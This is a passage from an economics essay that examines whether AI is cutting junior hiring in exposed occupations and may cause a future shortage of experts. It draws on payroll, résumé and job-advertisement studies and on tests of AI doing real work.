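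How long a beginner takes to become worth more than the software depends on how fast the break-even point moves. Suppose that today a person needs one year of experience to reach it. If that requirement rises by half a year every year, someone who starts now will meet it after two years. If it rises by 0.8 years every year, they will need five years. If it rises by a full year or more every year, the beginner never catches up, and a company that pays for the training never gets its money back. This is a simplified illustration of Fuller's idea, and real progress is unlikely to be so steady.

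Fuller's warning about a shortage of experts holds only if AI can replace beginners but not experts. He told Charter that current AI makes expertise more valuable, because experts ask better questions and are more likely to notice when a plausible answer is wrong. They may also recognise a good idea that looks like a mistake, such as a Go program's move that experts dismissed but that later proved brilliant. But he also raised the possibility that experts "will be training bot replacements for their expertise". On MINDWORKS he said that AI already reads medical images better than radiologists, and that companies will use some AI systems to monitor others. If those monitors work well, companies will need fewer experts to catch mistakes.

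Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, worked at the White House Council of Economic Advisers as a junior under President Clinton and chaired it under President Obama. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what its staff of 35 did. AI could not have done his work as chair, which was mostly attending meetings, briefing the president and testifying to Congress. He thinks AI under senior direction could do 95 percent of his junior job. Yet he says that job and the mentoring that came with it made him the person he is.

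So far this fits Fuller's argument closely. But Furman thinks AI could also do the work of some economists with decades of experience, because they too spend most of their time on analysis and writing. Junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House body, are probably safer than those economists, since much of their job is running meetings and building coalitions. If he is right, a company that gives juniors more contact with clients and colleagues may protect their jobs better than one that just waits for them to gain experience. Furman knows these jobs well but hasn't tested AI in them, and *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) reports objections from other people who have worked in economic policy.

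Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, has run such a test on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. These tasks are closer to a real job than most benchmarks because a model has to gather context and use tools. The best two models scored 65 percent on average. In a later round with six models, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities.

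These results don't contradict Furman, who assumes that senior economists would direct the AI and decide what to do with its work. They suggest that in late 2026 companies still need people who can find and fix AI's mistakes, though that may not last. When the Epoch researcher Anson Ho first tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. A credit analyst who starts in 2026 and needs three to five years to learn the difficult cases will be ready between 2029 and 2031. If AI can handle those cases by then, the company will have paid for training it didn't need. Otherwise, companies that stopped hiring will be competing for the few analysts others trained.

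## Does the hiring data bear the argument out?

Fuller's warning combines four claims: companies are hiring fewer juniors in jobs exposed to AI, AI is the cause, the tasks it takes over are the ones juniors learned on, and companies will later run short of experts. The evidence is strongest for the fall in junior hiring and gets weaker with each later claim.

### Fewer juniors in exposed jobs

The best evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and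 grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had about 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the rest.

By contrast, the number of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent. Young workers left their jobs less often than before, and departures fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed fifth. The gap therefore comes from hiring, as in Fuller's example of a company that keeps its credit analysts but stops recruiting first-years.

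The headline figure has risen with each version of the research, from 13 percent to 16 percent to 19 percent, but part of the rise comes from a change of method. The first two figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to each firm. The 19 percent is a plain comparison of growth rates. By that measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025 and grew by about four percentage points over the next eleven months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a fall among young workers when they compare occupations within the same firm, but those estimates are less precise and changed more when they improved their data.

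Government surveys also show a much smaller gap. In the payroll data, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell about 13 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey, the gap was about 2 points and could have been zero. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly match, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. Fuller's credit analysts, consultants and lawyers mostly work in those industries, so the discrepancy weakens claims about young workers in general more than it weakens his.

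The payroll sample contains few very small firms, so some of the missing junior jobs may have moved to companies outside it. The Harvard and INSEAD research found that start-ups built around AI hire fewer beginners than other start-ups, so they probably don't account for many of those jobs.

Age is also only a rough guide to experience, since a 24-year-old may have worked for six years and a 40-year-old may be starting a new career. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) looked at seniority more directly in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. Their May 2026 update uses the LinkedIn résumés of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. The company that supplied the résumés classed each position as junior or senior based on the job, the person's work history and their age. Senior employment kept growing until the data ended in early 2025. Junior employment levelled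 off in mid-2022 and was falling by mid-2023.

### Whether AI is the cause

Junior employment stopped growing in mid-2022, several months before ChatGPT was released, so AI can't explain why it stopped. In the payroll data, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, and has since fallen by about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the first 13 points of that fall to the end of the pandemic boom, which was over by November 2022. If the market had only been returning to normal, the decline should have stopped then, but it continued for another 17 points.

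Education is harder to rule out as an explanation, because exposed occupations tend to employ graduates, and something other than AI, such as disrupted studies during the pandemic, may have hurt recent graduates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 points to 9 and is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. They treat the two figures as a range. AI is particularly good at the knowledge colleges teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect. By contrast, adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates or leaving out computer occupations barely changes the result, which counts against two popular alternative explanations. The researchers still call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

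Hosseini and Lichtinger test the argument more directly, because they compare firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't. They searched almost 200 million job advertisements for AI terms, then used a language model to pick out the ones seeking someone to build generative AI into a firm's work. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one such advertisement by March 2025. The 10,433 adopters were under 4 percent of the firms but employed 16 percent of the workers.

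From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms. Within six quarters of the start of 2023, it had fallen by about 9 percent at adopters relative to the others, while senior employment stayed on its earlier path. Slower hiring accounts for the fall, since juniors at adopters became less likely to leave. Hosseini and Lichtinger found about the same result when they compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which rules out trouble that hit both groups equally as the cause.

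The fall began in the first quarter of 2023, which is suspiciously early for AI to be the cause. Few companies had reorganised work around AI by then, and many of the adopters did not post their first advertisement until 2024 or 2025. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers stopped hiring for work they expected AI to do soon, since it is cheaper not to hire someone than to dismiss them later. They can't test this directly, and they note that the fall may be temporary if managers expected too much of AI.

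The timing fits the argument better when they align firms by the date of their first advertisement. Junior employment starts to fall about two quarters after that date and is down 8 percent after eight quarters. But adopters had 546 employees on average, compared with 108 at other firms, and about half of adopters were in information or professional services. The other firms are therefore an imperfect guide to what adopters would have done without AI.

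Phil Hill's education newsletter, On EdTech, published a broader criticism of the AI explanation, aimed mainly at *No Country for Young Grads*, in which the Burning Glass Institute argues that AI has permanently changed how graduates become experts. The newsletter's author accepts that there is a slump. Unemployment among 20- to 24-year-olds with a degree rose from 5.2 percent in 2018 and 2019 to 6.2 percent in the two years to June 2025. But the author objects that Burning Glass builds on models such as the one in *The Expertise Upheaval*, which estimate what AI could do, and then relies on employers' anecdotes to argue that AI is already doing it. The models also assume that demand for each role stays constant and that companies adopt AI smoothly, when in practice companies have to redesign work, retrain people and justify the cost. Young graduates' position was also already worsening in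 the late 2010s.

The criticism of the models is fair, and Fuller's own observations support it. If adoption was as slow as he told Chatterji in July 2025, AI could have caused large losses by then only if managers were cutting back in advance. But the objection about what AI *could* do doesn't apply to Hosseini and Lichtinger, who classify firms by what the firms actually did. A long decline doesn't fit the payroll data either, because young workers in exposed occupations were in about the same relative position in November 2022 as in 2018 and 2019. The newsletter's author thinks Burning Glass is probably right about the longer term, and mainly worries that colleges will prepare for that future and neglect whatever is hurting graduates now.

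European results are mixed. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite Swedish research in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by about 5.5 percent relative to less exposed ones at the same employers. They also cite Danish research that found no effect of AI adoption on earnings or hours. AI has probably caused part of the fall in American junior hiring, but nobody knows yet whether it caused most of the fall.

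### The tasks that left junior jobs

If Fuller is right, AI should be taking over particular tasks that beginners used to do, which is a more specific prediction than a fall in hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger ran the closest test of this so far. They had a language model match each of 355,013 job advertisements from 1,000 firms to tasks on a standard list, then compared how often each task appeared before and after the release of ChatGPT.

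Adopters' junior advertisements became less likely to mention the tasks most exposed to AI. Compared with other firms, the most exposed tasks declined by 15 to 17 percentage points more than the least exposed. For instance, an adopter might still advertise for a junior paralegal but be less likely to mention summarising documents. Senior advertisements did not change in this way. However, the statistical support is borderline. The result for junior advertisements narrowly misses the 5 percent significance threshold, and the difference between junior and senior advertisements meets it in one version of the analysis but not in another.

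Hosseini and Lichtinger also checked whether tasks that seniors used to do had moved into junior job advertisements, and found no sign of this up to early 2025. This matters for Fuller's argument because juniors who lose routine work could still become experts if they got harder work sooner. PwC found growing demand for judgment in early-career staff in exposed occupations, which may mean that junior jobs are getting harder, but an employer can ask for judgment without giving a beginner work that develops it.

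Records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, also suggest that AI is replacing junior work. Anthropic separates conversations in which people hand over a task from those in which they work on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over. Employment growth at ages 22 to 25 was about 10 percent lower with each increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) in this kind of use. The effect shrank with age and almost vanished by the forties. Where people mainly worked with the model, young workers' employment did not fall in the same way, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster.

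The hiring data don't show that juniors learned from the tasks they lost. Job ads for paralegals mention document review regardless of how much beginners learn from it. To find out, researchers would need to compare people who started before a firm automated the task with people who started after, and see how well each group handled difficult cases a few years into the job.

### Checking the 2025 report's occupations

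Software developers are an awkward case for *The Expertise Upheaval*. The report appears to list them among the mastery roles that AI will make much easier to enter, yet Brynjolfsson and colleagues name software development and customer support among the exposed occupations in which early-career employment has fallen substantially. The evidence for the listing is a summary that Boston reprinted from NotebookLM, Google's AI research tool. Boston read the whole report and neither corrects nor confirms that detail. Customer service is a less awkward case, because the report does not predict that AI will make that job much easier to enter.

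The same summary puts computer programmers and web developers among the growth roles that AI will close to beginners. In American job statistics, programmers usually write code to a design, while developers also produce the design, so there may be a reason the report separates them. But the distinction is slight, and a company that needs fewer people to write code may also hire fewer junior developers. Including web developers is also odd because building websites was one of Fuller's own examples of work that AI would open up.

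The report could still be right about developers despite falling employment, because a job can become easier to qualify for while the number of posts falls. Suppose 500 people qualify for 100 junior posts. If AI then doubles the number who qualify to 1,000 and employers cut the posts to 80, each qualified person's chance of getting one drops from 20 percent to 8 percent. Fuller told Charter only that more people would be "at least prima facie, qualified", and the report's main claim is about the expertise jobs require rather than how many jobs there will be.

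Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, explain why employment can fall in an occupation that has become easier to enter. Automating a job's expert tasks widens the pool of workers who can do it, which tends to raise employment, but it also leaves less work for people to do, which tends to lower it. Employment falls if the second effect is larger.

A better test is who gets the jobs. If AI has opened software development to outsiders, the beginners companies hire in 2026 should have weaker technical credentials than those they hired in 2022, and the extra competition should be holding down their pay. But for much of the period after ChatGPT's release, young developers' pay grew somewhat faster than older developers'. Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that companies may have stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners. The difference also shrank towards the end of their data, but the pay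 figures still give no sign that software development has become easier to get into.

Hosseini and Lichtinger's figures on universities are a little more encouraging. At firms that adopted AI, junior employment fell most among graduates of mid-ranking universities and less among those from the most and least prestigious. If employers cared less about credentials, graduates of the least prestigious universities should have done relatively well, as they did, but so should those from mid-ranking ones. The figures also cover all junior jobs, including many that the 2025 report predicts will close.

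Another result in the payroll data is less favourable to the hopeful half of Fuller's argument. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored occupations by how much codified knowledge they require, based on formal education and subjects such as mathematics and law. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations with higher scores. Mastery roles depend on this kind of knowledge, so if AI is helping more beginners qualify for them, that help has not yet produced more jobs overall. However, the pattern is no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjust for the share of graduates, and their score does not match the report's categories.

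The fifth of occupations most exposed to AI includes both paralegals and marketing specialists, which the report predicts will close to new entrants, and network administrators, which it predicts will open to them. The average fall in young workers' employment across that fifth therefore can't show whether the report sorted the occupations correctly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues publish monthly results for individual occupations, so someone could take the report's 273 occupations and compare the two groups directly. Checking whether entry had widened would also require data on the education and experience of new hires.

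### The missing experts

Fuller's prediction of a shortage of experts is the hardest to check because experts take so long to train. He estimates that a credit analyst needs three to five years to become useful on difficult cases, so an analyst whom a company didn't hire in 2023 would have reached that point between 2026 and 2028. Partners in law and consulting firms take longer to train. As of late 2026, most experienced people in exposed occupations began their careers before ChatGPT, so their stable or growing employment doesn't show whether a shortage is coming.

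Even a large cut in training takes years to affect the number of experts. Suppose experts in an occupation work for 30 years once trained, and companies cut each year's intake of trainees by a fifth from 2023. If training takes four years, the first smaller group becomes expert in 2027. By the end of 2031, five smaller groups have finished training, but the occupation has only about 3 percent fewer experts than it would have had (5 × 20% ÷ 30). The loss could affect individual firms sooner, especially if they depend on a few exceptional people.

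Productivity figures won't reveal the problem early either. According to Brookings' *Borrowed expertise*, today's gains from AI come largely from people who built their expertise before AI existed. A company can therefore report higher output per worker for years while it trains too few successors. Promoting more of its remaining juniors may make up some of the shortfall. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior promotions rose slightly at companies that adopted AI, but by far less than hiring fell.

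By about 2030, researchers could use résumés to compare people who started after 2023 at firms that adopted generative AI with those who started at other firms, and see how many reached senior jobs. They would also need to look at pay, because companies may turn out to need fewer experts. If experts become scarce while companies still need them, their pay should rise. The signs so far are mixed. Among older workers in exposed jobs, starting pay for new hires has risen modestly faster than elsewhere, but pay for people who stayed with their employer has risen more slowly.
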